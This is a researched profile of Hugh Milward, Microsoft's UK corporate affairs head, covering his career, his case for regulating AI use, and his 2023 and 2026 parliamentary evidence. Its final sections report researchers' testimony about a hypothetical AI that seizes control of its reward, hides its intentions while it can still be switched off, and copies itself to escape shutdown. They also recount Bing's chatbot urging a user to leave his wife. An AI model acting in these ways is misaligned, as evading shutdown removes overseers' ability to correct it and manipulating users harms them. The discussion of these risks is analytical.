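# Hugh Milward, Microsoft's head of corporate, external and legal affairs in the UK

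## Who is Hugh Milward, and what is his job at Microsoft?

Hugh Milward has led Microsoft's corporate, external and legal affairs (CELA) department in the United Kingdom since 2016. The department handles the company's legal work, government relations, public policy positions and corporate responsibility programme. Milward, who is not a lawyer, has a background in politics and corporate affairs, and worked for McDonald's and Starbucks before he took the post.

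People who follow AI policy mostly know Milward from House of Commons records. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists him as a witness to its inquiry into the governance of AI on 22 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. Jen Gennai of Google and Adrian Joseph of the telecoms group BT were on the same panel. He returned in February and April 2026 to answer questions for Microsoft on investment, data centres and work. He spoke each time as the company's representative, so the transcripts are much better evidence of what Microsoft wanted MPs to hear than of what Milward himself believes.

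### What the department does

Milward described the job in *60 seconds with Hugh Milward*, an interview Microsoft published when he was appointed. He said his team negotiated contracts with major customers, helped firms with privacy and security questions when they worked with Microsoft, and dealt with policymakers thinking about the country's technological future. He also oversaw the company's philanthropy and its corporate responsibility programme.

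Contracts and lobbying often concern the same thing, such as the agreements that let personal data move between Britain and the European Union. Milward called these agreements "crucial" in February 2026, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) on trade. He said that without them Microsoft would fall back on standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made legal terms for moving data, and that the work would be harder and more expensive. A department like his therefore has a reason to argue for the agreements in Westminster, and it has to write the contracts if the agreements lapse.

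The job also has a commercial side. An undated biography from BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic trade association, lists him as a member of Microsoft's UK management board. The first task it lists for him is helping organisations "overcome legal and regulatory hurdles to their technology adoption". Organisations that do so are quite likely to become Microsoft customers, or bigger ones. Some of his work is publicity. In a LinkedIn post that appears on me.sh's *Hugh Milward*, a machine-written profile, he promotes a Microsoft report on AI in public services and the finding that AI could save the British public sector 23 million hours a week.

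His team is the British part of a worldwide department under Brad Smith, one of Microsoft's most senior executives. The department has more than 1,300 people in 55 countries and also handles patents, intellectual property and corporate governance, according to *Brad Smith*, an undated speaker's biography from the digital rights conference RightsCon. The Australian and New Zealand team seems to do similar work. Microsoft's *Executive Biographies* lists its responsibilities as commercial legal advice, regulatory compliance and public policy.

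Milward is not the only person who speaks for Microsoft in Parliament. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that Chloe MacEwen, Microsoft's senior director of UK government affairs, was the company's witness when the committee took evidence on the competition bill in June 2023. UK Parliament's *Microsoft*, an entry in Parliament's database, lists ten job titles for the company, including a director of public policy in its Office of Responsible AI. A search under Milward's name alone will therefore miss evidence that others have given Parliament on Microsoft's behalf.

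### Career before the appointment

There is little evidence about Milward's early career. According to me.sh, he began as a researcher in the House of Commons, worked for the public relations firm Weber Shandwick, and was deputy managing director of TLG Communications, another agency. The profile omits dates, the MP he worked for and his clients. Three other biographies are consistent with this outline, but none mentions the Commons job or either agency, so those posts remain unconfirmed. BritishAmerican Business and CogX's *Hugh Millward*, a conference biography that misspells his surname, both describe a background in politics, corporate affairs and reputation management. In Eventible's *Hugh Milward*, a first-person speaker listing, he claims some 25 years in corporate affairs, partly in consultancy.

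Weber Shandwick is a plausible employer for a former parliamentary researcher because its London business included public affairs, which means advising companies on how to deal with government. A Reuters Institute biography of Colin Byrne, the firm's European head, lists Microsoft among the clients. Nothing shows that Milward worked on the Microsoft account, so his connection with the company can't be traced to it.

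McDonald's and Starbucks are better documented as his previous employers, because Microsoft itself named them in 2016. It is unclear when he worked for each, or in which order. Both are large American consumer brands whose corporate affairs staff spend much of their time on the company's reputation with the public. That experience is relevant to why Microsoft chose him.

### The 2016 appointment

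Microsoft made Milward its Senior Director of Corporate, External and Legal Affairs in the UK in May 2016. In the interview, he said the company had never before given such a post to someone from outside the legal profession. He did not say whether he meant in the UK or worldwide.

The British history supports the narrower claim. In 2003 Microsoft UK created a combined post, director of law and corporate affairs, and hired Rowan Winter Vevers, the UK general counsel of the IT company Atos, to fill it. The Lawyer's *Microsoft wins Atos in-houser for new role* describes Winter Vevers as leading a legal team of six in Reading and a government affairs team of three in London. In 2013 Chris Parker, an English barrister and former senior counsel for Apple in Europe, headed the team. Microsoft's *Chris Parker* (2013) lists his main areas as software licensing, intellectual property and competition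 law, and credits him with a central part in settling a European Commission investigation into a former employer, the computer maker Digital Equipment.

Parker's record would suit a company when a regulator has already opened a case. Milward described a different approach, which he called "outside-in". He would listen to what government and society were saying about Microsoft, and the company would adjust its business in response. He also spoke of comparing Microsoft's work with what society expected.

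The choice suggests that by 2016 Microsoft UK saw leading the department as a political and reputational job, with lawyers below to do the legal work. This inference rests on one appointment and Microsoft's interview with its own executive. Milward's promise to listen was an easy one to make when he was promoted, and he gave no example of a product or policy that the company had changed because of outside criticism.

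Milward expressed the same idea ten years later. In February 2026 Dan Aldridge, a Labour MP, told him that the public did not trust American AI companies and asked what safeguards protected the public sector's digital systems. Milward began by saying that he wanted Microsoft to "stay curious and try to understand what people are concerned about". This did not answer the question, and the chair immediately asked it again more sharply.

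### Titles since 2016

His title was still Senior Director when he took over, and he was General Manager by February 2023. In February 2026 he introduced himself to MPs as vice-president of corporate affairs for Microsoft in the UK, and he did so again in April, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) on AI and the workforce. His title on me.sh is Vice President, External Affairs. The press has been slower to update his title. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a digest of a report by the technology news site The Register, still listed him as senior director in 2026.

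Both versions of the vice president's title omit the word "legal". Milward may no longer run the legal team, or he may equally have shortened a long title when speaking to MPs. No public source confirms which, though me.sh still lists him as head of the full CELA team.

The biographies do not give the year Milward joined Microsoft. The 2016 interview does not make clear whether he was hired from outside or already worked there, though it lists only McDonald's and Starbucks as previous roles, which is weak evidence that he came from outside. He was promoted to vice president between February 2023 and February 2026, but the exact date is unknown. The latest dated record of him in the job is the hearing of 14 April 2026, and whether he still holds it in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

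### Outside posts

Milward has held a string of positions outside the company, and here too the dates are missing. The BritishAmerican Business biography has four of them:

- a seat on that association's own board of directors;
- a directorship of the New West End Company, which represents shops and property owners in central London, where he chaired the public affairs committee;
- a place on the "SE Council", presumably the south-east regional council, of the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' organisation;
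- a place on the advisory board of the Institute of Coding, a partnership of universities and employers for digital training.

Milward's machine-written profile on me.sh lists two more roles, one with the Digital Skills Council, which brings government and industry together on training, and an advisory one with the Girls' Education Skills Partnership. The profile is the only source for both, as it is for the Commons job. He is also a Fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, a membership body with a broad interest in social questions.

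Such posts give a company's representative regular contact with officials and other firms outside formal lobbying meetings. They also let Microsoft join others in raising shared interests with government, which ministers may find easier to accept than a request from one American corporation. Microsoft has an obvious stake in the work of the skills bodies, since its software is easier to sell when workers can use it. The West End post has no such link to technology and seems to stem from his years in retail brands.

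BritishAmerican Business and Microsoft made the same point at the hearing on the afternoon of 10 February 2026. An MP, Antonia Bance, told Milward's panel that the association, which also gave evidence that day, had criticised a recent technology deal between Britain and the United States for lacking rules on data flows. She asked how much such rules mattered to investment, and Milward used the word "crucial" in his reply. The association and the company did not necessarily coordinate, since many of the association's members would want the same rules. Milward's biography is undated, so it cannot show that he was still on the association's board.

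### What a select committee can and cannot do

Milward has made most of his public comments about AI to select committees, which are groups of MPs or peers who examine a subject or a government department, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations. Committees choose their own inquiries, and some are long. The one on AI governance lasted from October 2022 to May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023). Parliament publishes the witnesses' answers, known as oral evidence, soon after each hearing in a transcript with numbered questions. It published the transcript of Milward's 2023 hearing within two days.

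A Commons committee can summon people and documents, although most witnesses come by invitation. Enforcement is weak. When Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee, the House found him in contempt in 2019 but only admonished him. A committee cannot compel people who live abroad to attend, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook turned down repeated requests from the same committee in 2018. When MPs want an answer from an American technology company, its senior person in London is often the best witness they can get.

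Witnesses must tell Parliament the truth, and nobody can sue them for what they tell a committee. Liam Byrne, who chaired the February 2026 hearing, reminded Milward's panel that they were "under an obligation to be candid with Parliament". After the hearing, Microsoft therefore had to correct Milward's account of how a sanctioned official at the International Criminal Court lost his email, and it apologised for the inaccuracy.

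Committees cannot change the law, fine a company or order a minister to act. By convention the government replies to a committee's report within two months, but it can reject every recommendation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science and Technology Committee, gave a recent example in *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026). The committee had concluded that British public services depend heavily on a few American technology suppliers. In its reply, the government could not say how much it spent on digital services or with whom.

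The format also limits what a transcript can reveal. Milward shared each panel with two other witnesses. The panels took 35 numbered questions in February 2026 and 31 in April, so he seldom had to defend a claim for more than two or three questions in a row.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

When Milward appeared before MPs in February 2023, Microsoft's position in AI rested largely on the work of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in January 2023 it announced a further investment over several years, which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI ran its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft built OpenAI's large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce and interpret language) into its own products. Two weeks before the hearing, Microsoft had released a new version of its search engine, Bing,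 that used one of these models.

The two companies loosened the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. Microsoft then held about 27% of OpenAI. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

In April 2026 Milward told MPs that Microsoft was "primarily an orchestration layer rather than a model developer". He meant that it mainly gives customers access to AI services. It offers around 10,000 of them, which he had said two months earlier came from hundreds of different providers. This is a fair description of Azure, but it leaves out Microsoft's large share in OpenAI and plays down Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman that develops the company's own models. In February Milward had cited that division's London base as an investment in Britain. The distinction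 also matters for regulation, because rules for companies that build AI models would fall first on OpenAI and Suleyman's division, whereas rules for particular uses of AI would fall more heavily on customers who use Microsoft's services.

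## How does he think AI should be regulated?

Milward thinks the law should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself. Under this approach, called use-based regulation, a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI would follow medical rules and a bank that uses it to decide on loans would follow financial ones, regardless of who built the system. The alternative, model-level regulation, puts duties on the developer, such as testing a model or obtaining a licence before releasing it. Milward argued for use-based rules in February 2023, and by November Microsoft was also asking Parliament to license the most powerful models.

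### The hearing of 22 February 2023

Milward appeared in the second session of the Science and Technology Committee's inquiry. The government was about to publish a white paper, a formal statement of policy proposals, on AI regulation. The committee wanted witnesses' views on it beforehand, according to its meeting notice, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

Jen Gennai had founded the Google team that checked products against the company's AI principles. Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, also sat on the AI Council, so one of the three industry witnesses was already advising the government on the policy under discussion.

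Milward wants regulation of AI's uses and not of the technology. The Independent's *Strong UK regulation of AI will protect the public, MPs told* makes all three companies appear to share this view, but that oversimplifies the other two positions. Gennai agreed with him about uses but stressed that Google also set limits while it was developing a system. Joseph supported the government's plan to rely on existing regulators in each sector, but also wanted someone to look at problems that cut across sectors, such as bias, and to define unacceptable risk.

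### Regulating uses

Milward said at least four times that he would regulate how AI is used, according to the Science and Technology Committee's transcript. The first time, Bell had asked about political bias in ChatGPT's answers, and Milward said he would regulate "the use case of AI". He did not say which use he meant or who would be responsible for it. Political bias was a hard case for his position because it comes from the training data and the developer's adjustments to the model, and a regulator would not want to stop people from asking a chatbot about politics.

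When Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked about China, Milward said that Britain cannot control how Chinese companies build AI but can control how people use it in Britain. The same rule would apply to Chinese and American AI, so Britain could "worry less about where it is developed".

This is a real advantage, because a British regulator can inspect a British hospital or police force far more easily than a laboratory in Beijing. The advantage is smaller when a fraudster or propagandist abroad uses an AI system to target people in Britain. Britain can also regulate products made abroad. It sets safety standards for imported toys and medicines, and can keep them off the market if they fail.

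Stringer also asked whether Milward was concerned that the Chinese state might use Microsoft's products to repress the Uyghurs. A law on how AI is used in Britain could not prevent that, so Milward turned to the terms on which Microsoft licenses its technology.

### The facial recognition example

Milward described facial recognition as "dual use". The same technology, he said, could find a cancer in a scan, a missing child, a military target or a citizen whom a regime wanted to "haul in". If governments restricted particular uses rather than the technology itself, they could outlaw the surveillance without stopping hospitals from using the technology to find cancer. A company could make the same distinction in its contracts, he argued, by licensing the technology for one use and refusing to license it for another.

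The example works for the missing child and the wanted citizen, because face-matching software compares a face with a list of faces, and the police can use the same product to search for either person by changing the list. It does not work as well for cancer detection. The underlying methods overlap with those of facial recognition, but developers train cancer detection systems on medical scans and sell them as separate products, so a law on face-matching software would not affect them. Milward had a good argument against restricting image recognition in general, but it is much weaker against a narrow rule for one kind of system.

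He told Stringer that Microsoft had already made decisions about which uses to allow, but he described none of them. One public example dates from April 2019, when Brad Smith, the department's worldwide head, said that Microsoft had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. He said developers had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men, so officers would have wrongly stopped too many women and members of minorities. The case supports what Milward said about licences. It also shows how hard it is to separate a use from the technology, since this use was unacceptable partly because of how the model had been built.

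A licence is weaker than a law because Microsoft writes the terms and decides whether to enforce them, and a customer it refuses can try another supplier.

### Can companies regulate themselves?

Years earlier, Milward had argued for corporate restraint at a Digital Ethics Summit held by techUK, a trade association for technology companies, where he said that companies needed to "draw a line" on what was acceptable. Microsoft's article about his remarks is headlined *Companies should focus on AI ethics even if it hits profits*, but that claim is Microsoft's paraphrase and does not appear in any of the remarks it quotes from him. The article is undated, but the digital minister spoke at the same event, and the government published *Margot James' speech at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit* on 12 December 2018.

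His emphasis was different in 2018 than in 2023. He listed "regulation of facial recognition", a technology rather than a use, among three priorities. He also welcomed governments' attempts to regulate AI while companies were still developing it, and said the gap between adoption and regulation should be as narrow as possible. Microsoft's position on facial recognition at that time covered both the product and its uses, since Smith had called earlier that month for laws that would let outsiders test the systems for accuracy and bias, and would limit police surveillance.

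At the 2023 hearing Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked whether Parliament could let AI companies regulate themselves, given that self-regulation had failed with social media. Milward replied that "the need is to regulate the use rather than the AI itself". He wanted the law to apply only once somebody puts a system to use, which would leave developers regulating themselves until then.

Later events give some support to her suspicion. Gennai had told the same hearing that Google did not develop technology for weapons or surveillance. Google dropped both pledges from its AI principles in February 2025, which it was free to do because no law required them.

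### Harms that come before use

Milward gave some of the best evidence against regulating only how AI is used. Just before Butler's question about self-regulation, he said that social media companies could never solve their problems by hiring more content moderators unless they also dealt with the algorithm. When Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, later asked about systems that might escape human control, he said that principles should define how an algorithm operates as well as how people use it, and that "getting both of them right" was very important.

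Perhaps he meant that the law should cover how AI is used, and companies' own principles should cover how it is designed. That would fit his answer to Butler, but it fits his answer to Fletcher less well, because she had asked about the role of regulators and he said that Parliament should keep an eye on extreme cases too.

Several kinds of harm can arise before anyone puts an AI system to a regulated use, including during training. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the head of UK Music, told the committee that people were feeding musicians' work into AI systems without permission. If this wrongs the musicians, it does so before training ends.

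Bias can also enter at this stage. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who gave evidence after Milward's panel, said that half the input for PaLM, a Google language model, came from social media. Thousands of businesses may build products on one such model. They inherit its flaws and can do little to find or correct them, yet under a rule that covered only the use of AI, each business would have to answer for the results separately.

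The most serious problem is a model that can help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. The law already forbids those uses, and another ban will not deter people who plan them. Once they have a copy of the model, a regulator can do very little. The developer has the best chance of preventing the harm, by testing the model before release and protecting it from theft.

There are still reasons to regulate AI by use, though they don't show that regulating uses is enough. Many of the harms AI causes are familiar, such as an unfairly refused loan or a wrong diagnosis. These harms depend heavily on context, which financial and medical regulators understand better than a general AI regulator would. Rules on models can also burden developers whose systems never hurt anyone.

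Fletcher compared simple AI systems to a Ford Model T and advanced ones to a Bugatti Veyron, and asked whether the same regulation would suit both. Milward said the type of car would make no difference, because the law would regulate its use. Britain does regulate how cars are used, through driving tests and speed limits, but it also requires manufacturers to get a new model approved as safe before they sell it.

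### The Warnock comparison

Milward wanted AI regulation to set broad principles and leave regulators and companies to work out the details, with regular reviews. Stephen Metcalfe, another Conservative, asked him what Parliament could do now to avoid regrets in 50 years. Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher who led an official inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology, which reported in 1984. He said her principles had lasted because they did not try to solve specific technical problems, and that they had guided discoveries nobody could foresee "without crushing the opportunity for innovation".

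Warnock's committee recommended something much stricter than broad aims. It proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament adopted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers need a licence before they begin a project on human embryos, and breaking the 14-day limit is a crime whatever the purpose of the research.

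This approach is awkward for someone who wants to regulate only uses, because it restricts the research itself. The closest equivalent in AI would be a licence to train a powerful model and a fixed limit that no developer could cross. Milward could fairly reply that the licences depend on purpose, since the authority may approve embryo research only for aims listed in the law, such as treating infertility or serious disease. But the 14-day limit applies whatever the purpose.

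He was also only partly right about why the system lasted. The 14-day limit is very specific, which probably helped, because scientists and the public could see where the line was. The wording of the Act caused more trouble. Cloning made it possible to create an embryo without fertilisation, and in 2001 the High Court ruled that the Act did not cover such embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. This supports Milward's other suggestion, that governments should review their rules regularly when a technology is changing quickly.

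### "How not to do it"

Metcalfe ended the session by asking which countries Britain should learn from. Milward said he would look to the European Union "for a model of how not to do it". Earlier he had said the EU's plans would stifle innovation without solving the problems they were meant to solve.

He did not identify any provision that he objected to. This matters because the draft AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by use. It banned a few uses and put heavy duties on others, such as choosing job applicants. Katherine Holden of techUK made a more precise criticism. She said that a static list of high-risk applications would not keep up with the technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

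The EU draft moved further from Milward's position after he spoke. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed duties on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Executives from 150 businesses protested that the law would heavily regulate these models "regardless of their use cases". Milward had made almost the same argument in February, before the Parliament adopted this text.

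Joseph was milder. He recommended Singapore and thought "some elements of the EU" were worth studying. Gennai preferred to start from the work of international bodies such as the OECD.

Metcalfe also allowed each witness one request to the government. Milward asked it to keep its current approach, and warned that international investors increasingly saw Britain as a tough place to be regulated. Microsoft was one of those investors, and two weeks earlier the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, had provisionally found against Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard.

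### Microsoft's later proposals

Microsoft published a plan for governing AI in May 2023, three months after the hearing, and a British version after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. The British version, *Governing AI*, still favoured having existing regulators deal with applications, as Milward had, but it also called for "new regulations for these models themselves". Developers would need a licence to train and deploy the most powerful models and would have to meet safety requirements before releasing them. Data centres running these models would also need licences.

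Microsoft also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies. It compared them to the brakes on school buses and high-speed trains. This comparison works better than Milward's vehicle comparison because brakes are part of the machine.

Owen Larter, a director of public policy at Microsoft, made the same case to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November 2023, in evidence on large language models. He asked for a licensing regime for models more capable than those then available. Developers would have to show that they had tested a model thoroughly, dealt with the risks they found and protected it from theft.

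Rob Sherman of Meta doubted that licensing was wise. He said only large companies could afford to seek approval in advance, so licences would limit competition. He preferred to make developers assess their own models against agreed standards and document the results. A regulator could then check those results, much as auditors check a company's accounts.

Self-interest does not explain why Microsoft's position changed, because both approaches would suit the company. Licensing would be easier for Microsoft to bear than for a small rival, and use-only rules would fall mainly on its customers. Microsoft said that a year of working with the most advanced models had convinced it. Politics probably contributed too. OpenAI released GPT-4 three weeks after Milward's hearing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May, shortly before Microsoft published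 its first plan.

It is unclear whether Milward changed his mind. The contents page of the British plan names Smith, Microsoft UK's chief executive Clare Barclay and two other colleagues, but not Milward. He may have disagreed with the new policy, or simply have been presenting the company's older one in February.

By 2026 Microsoft's proposals were less definite. Ginny Badanes, who runs its Tech for Society programme, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She praised Britain for distinguishing between models and uses. Asked what the committee should recommend, she proposed "risk-based obligations for high-impact and high-capability AI systems". Obligations based on capability would regulate the technology as well as its uses, but she did not mention licences.

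### What the committee and the lawmakers decided

The government published its white paper in March 2023, five weeks after Milward gave evidence. Ministers proposed to focus on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", and to have existing regulators apply five broad principles, without new legislation at first. This was close to what he had recommended, but he can't take much credit, because the government had published a similar plan in July 2022. At the hearing he had said Britain was "currently getting it right".

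The committee, by then renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was less satisfied. In its interim report of August 2023, it quoted Milward's support for principles and his remark about the EU. It agreed that relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, but warned that the policy already risked falling behind the technology. It wanted ministers to "accelerate, not to pause", a phrase that *UK parliamentary committee sets the stage for the future of artificial intelligence* (2023), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, identified as the central message.

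MPs recommended a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament, mainly to give regulators a legal duty to take account of the white paper's principles. Such a bill would have strengthened use-based regulation, and Milward could have supported it without contradicting himself.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, in May 2024, went further towards regulating models. In its announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee still backed the sector-by-sector approach. But it said that nobody may be able to see how some models reach their answers, so it called for stronger testing of what they produce. It also asked the next government to name any developer that had refused to let the state's AI Safety Institute test a model before release.

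The committee also thought that £10 million of extra funding for regulators was "clearly insufficient". That is a serious problem for Milward's approach, which depends on many separate regulators understanding AI well enough to police it. According to *Governing the ungovernable*, a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee also recommended that Britain learn from other jurisdictions if it did legislate, so it evidently saw foreign laws as more than examples of what to avoid.

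Labour won the election that July and promised binding requirements for companies that develop the most powerful models, but by February 2026 it had not introduced a bill to impose them. British regulators were still applying existing laws on data protection, discrimination and finance to particular uses of AI, and developers were submitting models for government testing voluntarily. Ministers had targeted the technology itself in one area. Their criminal justice bill of February 2025 included an offence of possessing an AI tool made to generate images of child sexual abuse, whether or not anyone had used it.

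The EU has combined both approaches. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans certain uses and sets strict rules for high-risk ones, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. Since August 2025 the Act has also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most powerful models must test them and reduce any serious risks they find. The Commission's power to fine developers who break these rules was due to begin in August 2026. Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply with them, but Meta refused.

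## How has he answered worries about harmful or uncontrollable AI?

Milward told MPs in February 2023 that he was "not worried about the future". He thought Microsoft could find an AI system's faults by releasing it gradually, then fix them quickly, and that people would stay in charge because AI would assist them instead of acting alone. Gradual release works fairly well for ordinary faults, but he gave little answer when an MP asked about an AI system that nobody could switch off. Microsoft has since drafted rules for that problem.

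### Releasing Bing early

Six days before the Science and Technology Committee hearing, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's new Bing search engine. It included messages from the chatbot declaring love for Roose and urging him to leave his wife. At the hearing, Aaron Bell, the Conservative MP in the chair, asked Milward whether anything about ChatGPT's rapid spread concerned him. Milward brought up the episode himself, without naming Roose, and said, "We learned so much from that."

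Bell asked whether Microsoft had known this could happen. Milward did not answer directly. He said a company that built such a product in secret would get it wrong, so the company had to let some people use it and fix problems "almost in real time". Gennai agreed that only real use shows what people will do with a system, though she said her team at Google first tried to break its products in adversarial tests.

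Microsoft acted quickly. The day after Roose's article, it limited Bing conversations to five questions each because long ones tended to confuse the model. But its own staff could have discovered this by holding long conversations themselves. Users in India had also complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 about rude replies from a Bing chatbot, so Microsoft had either missed an early warning from public testing or failed to fix the problem.

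Dawn Butler asked how Microsoft chose its testers. Milward said engineers came first, then employees who volunteered, then members of the public who signed up, in small but growing numbers. Each group can find faults before a larger group encounters them.

This method finds common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A thousand testers who hold ten conversations each would together have only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. If 100 million people then hold one conversation a day, it will happen about 1,000 times a day. Testers also don't report harms they don't notice, such as false answers they believe. And a quick correction comes too late if the first failure leaks private data or helps someone make a weapon.

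People from different backgrounds notice different faults, so Butler asked whether Microsoft made sure its testers were diverse. "I actually don't know the answer to that," Milward said, and Bell suggested that he write to the committee. No such letter appears to be public, though he may have replied privately. His answer was honest but poor for a company that relied on testers to find its mistakes. Gennai said Google worked with civil rights and human rights groups as a product neared launch. Joseph knew that women made up 30% of the data scientists on BT's AI teams, although that figure covers the people who build systems, not those who test them.

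Milward also did not mention competition, which can make a company move faster from one group of testers to the next. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had told the Science and Technology Committee at its January hearing that Google, under pressure from OpenAI, had publicly declared itself willing to accept more risk in releasing AI tools.

### Bias, sources and privacy

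Bell warned that a chatbot's political answers could bring Microsoft the kind of trouble Facebook had faced over political advertising. Milward agreed. His remedy was the new Bing's numbered citations, which showed the source of each claim. He thought these were essential for the public and for a government that might use such a system to search its own bills and policies.

Numbered sources help readers who check them, but a source may be unreliable or may not support the sentence. Later in 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University tested four search engines of this kind, including Bing, and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences on average. Numbered sources do even less about political bias, because a chatbot can cite every claim accurately and still draw on one side's sources.

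When Butler turned to bias more generally, Milward said that AI could not correct society's biases, but that Microsoft wanted to avoid amplifying them. He pointed out that some people think the BBC is left-wing and others think it is right-wing. This is a sensible point about politics, where people disagree about what neutral would mean, but a poor guide to discrimination. Osborne had told MPs about an Amazon hiring algorithm that preferred men to women whose CVs were otherwise identical, and people can see that this is unfair without settling a political argument. Even a system that only copies existing bias can do more damage than one biased manager, since a company may use it on every applicant.

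Bell also asked whether Microsoft's workers could read what people typed into the chatbot. Milward first spoke about business customers, explaining that Lloyds could not see Vodafone's data. When Bell said he meant ordinary Bing users, Milward replied, "Search isn't encrypted." Bell concluded that individual workers could read a person's search history, and Milward did not correct him.

This was candid but imprecise. Bing encrypts a query on its way to Microsoft, which keeps outsiders from reading it, but Microsoft can then read it. Bell needed to know which employees had permission to look, for what purpose, and whether the company kept a record when they did, but Milward didn't tell him. These details matter more for a chatbot than for an ordinary search engine, because people may reveal far more in a long conversation than in a few search terms.

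### Tin roofs in India

Graham Stringer asked for an example of AI making a difference to climate change. Milward described a project in India that combined satellite images with temperature records to predict when a heatwave would reach areas with many tin-roofed houses. People could then lay hessian sacks on the roofs, which cools the rooms below and, he said, reduces deaths.

Stringer asked how this differed from the Met Office's forecasts. "It is almost the same," Milward said, adding that the Met Office was building its next supercomputer on Microsoft's cloud. He conceded more than he had to, because a forecast predicts only the heat. A charity also needs to know where people live under tin roofs, and satellite images can help show that.

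Butler doubted that anyone needed AI to know that a tin roof makes a house hot, and thought solar panels would probably be a better solution. She also worried that some organisations choose data to match what they are already doing. Milward replied that a charity with little money has to know where to go first, and that a computer works this out faster than pen and paper. This answers her first objection, but he gave no figures for houses treated or deaths prevented, so MPs could not tell how well the project worked or whether a simple map would have done as well. A useful map of roofs also doesn't show that a chatbot is safe.

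### "A co-pilot, not an autopilot"

Stephen Metcalfe asked the panel whether people should worry about where AI was heading. Milward said he was excited, largely because Microsoft worked on the principle that AI was "a co-pilot, not an autopilot" and would add to what people do without replacing them. Joseph called himself "uncomfortably excited". Gennai said Google had hired her to worry, but she was excited too, as long as there were guardrails.

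Microsoft also used the co-pilot idea as branding. The company already sold GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, and three weeks after the hearing it announced a Copilot for Word, Excel and its other office software. The principle describes how Microsoft chose to design its products at the time, a choice that Microsoft could change and other developers could ignore.

Keeping a person involved does not guarantee that the person is in control. Osborne had warned in January against a "human dummy" who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions. Metcalfe suggested that an AI might find people were hampering its task and remove them from the process. Milward responded by recommending Warnock's approach to regulation, but this did not resolve Metcalfe's concern.

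### Long-term planning algorithms

Katherine Fletcher then asked about "long-term planning algorithms" that would be smarter than people. She had heard about them four weeks earlier from Osborne and Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher at Oxford.

Cohen was worried about one kind of AI, which learns how the world works and then plans far ahead to earn as much reward as possible. Developers train it with rewards much as an owner trains a dog with treats. The dog has to obey to get treats unless it finds the cupboard and can help itself. Cohen argued that an AI much more capable than people would similarly seize control of whatever supplied its reward, then use all the energy it could to keep that control, leaving none for humans.

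Osborne's example was a dog in Paris in 1908. People chose to reward it with steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, but the reward led to behaviour they never wanted, as the dog began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them.

Metcalfe asked in January why nobody could just pull the plug. Cohen said people could do so today, but a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion while people could still switch it off, and might copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. He thought tests would do little to rule out a catastrophe. Metcalfe found all this unrealistic. Cohen saw only a small chance of such a system within five years, and said it might take more than 60. He did not think AI that only makes predictions carried the same danger, so he wanted the law to restrict the dangerous designs. Milward favoured a law limited to how people use AI, which would not restrict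 those designs.

Fletcher asked Milward whether people should turn on such a system only if they could turn it off again, and whether regulators should treat it differently from other AI. "I may not be the best person to answer this," he said. He said he did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, which weakens his claim that it was "certainly not something we are developing at Microsoft".

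Milward's confusion is understandable, since the term was unusual and Fletcher's question was long, but his assurance is harder to defend. Microsoft offered a service called Project Bonsai that used rewards to train software to run industrial equipment, though this was very far from what Cohen feared. More importantly, OpenAI's published aim was to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Earlier in the hearing, Milward had said that Microsoft invested in OpenAI because the two had the same values.

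Milward called switching a system off "always your option of last resort". Fletcher pointed out that, according to earlier evidence, this might be impossible with a sufficiently intelligent system. Milward said he did not know who would be developing such a system in a company like his. He never addressed her point, which was central because a last resort is useful only if it works. He said Parliament should prepare for the most extreme cases as well as the most common ones, and should have some mechanism to prevent them, but did not suggest one.

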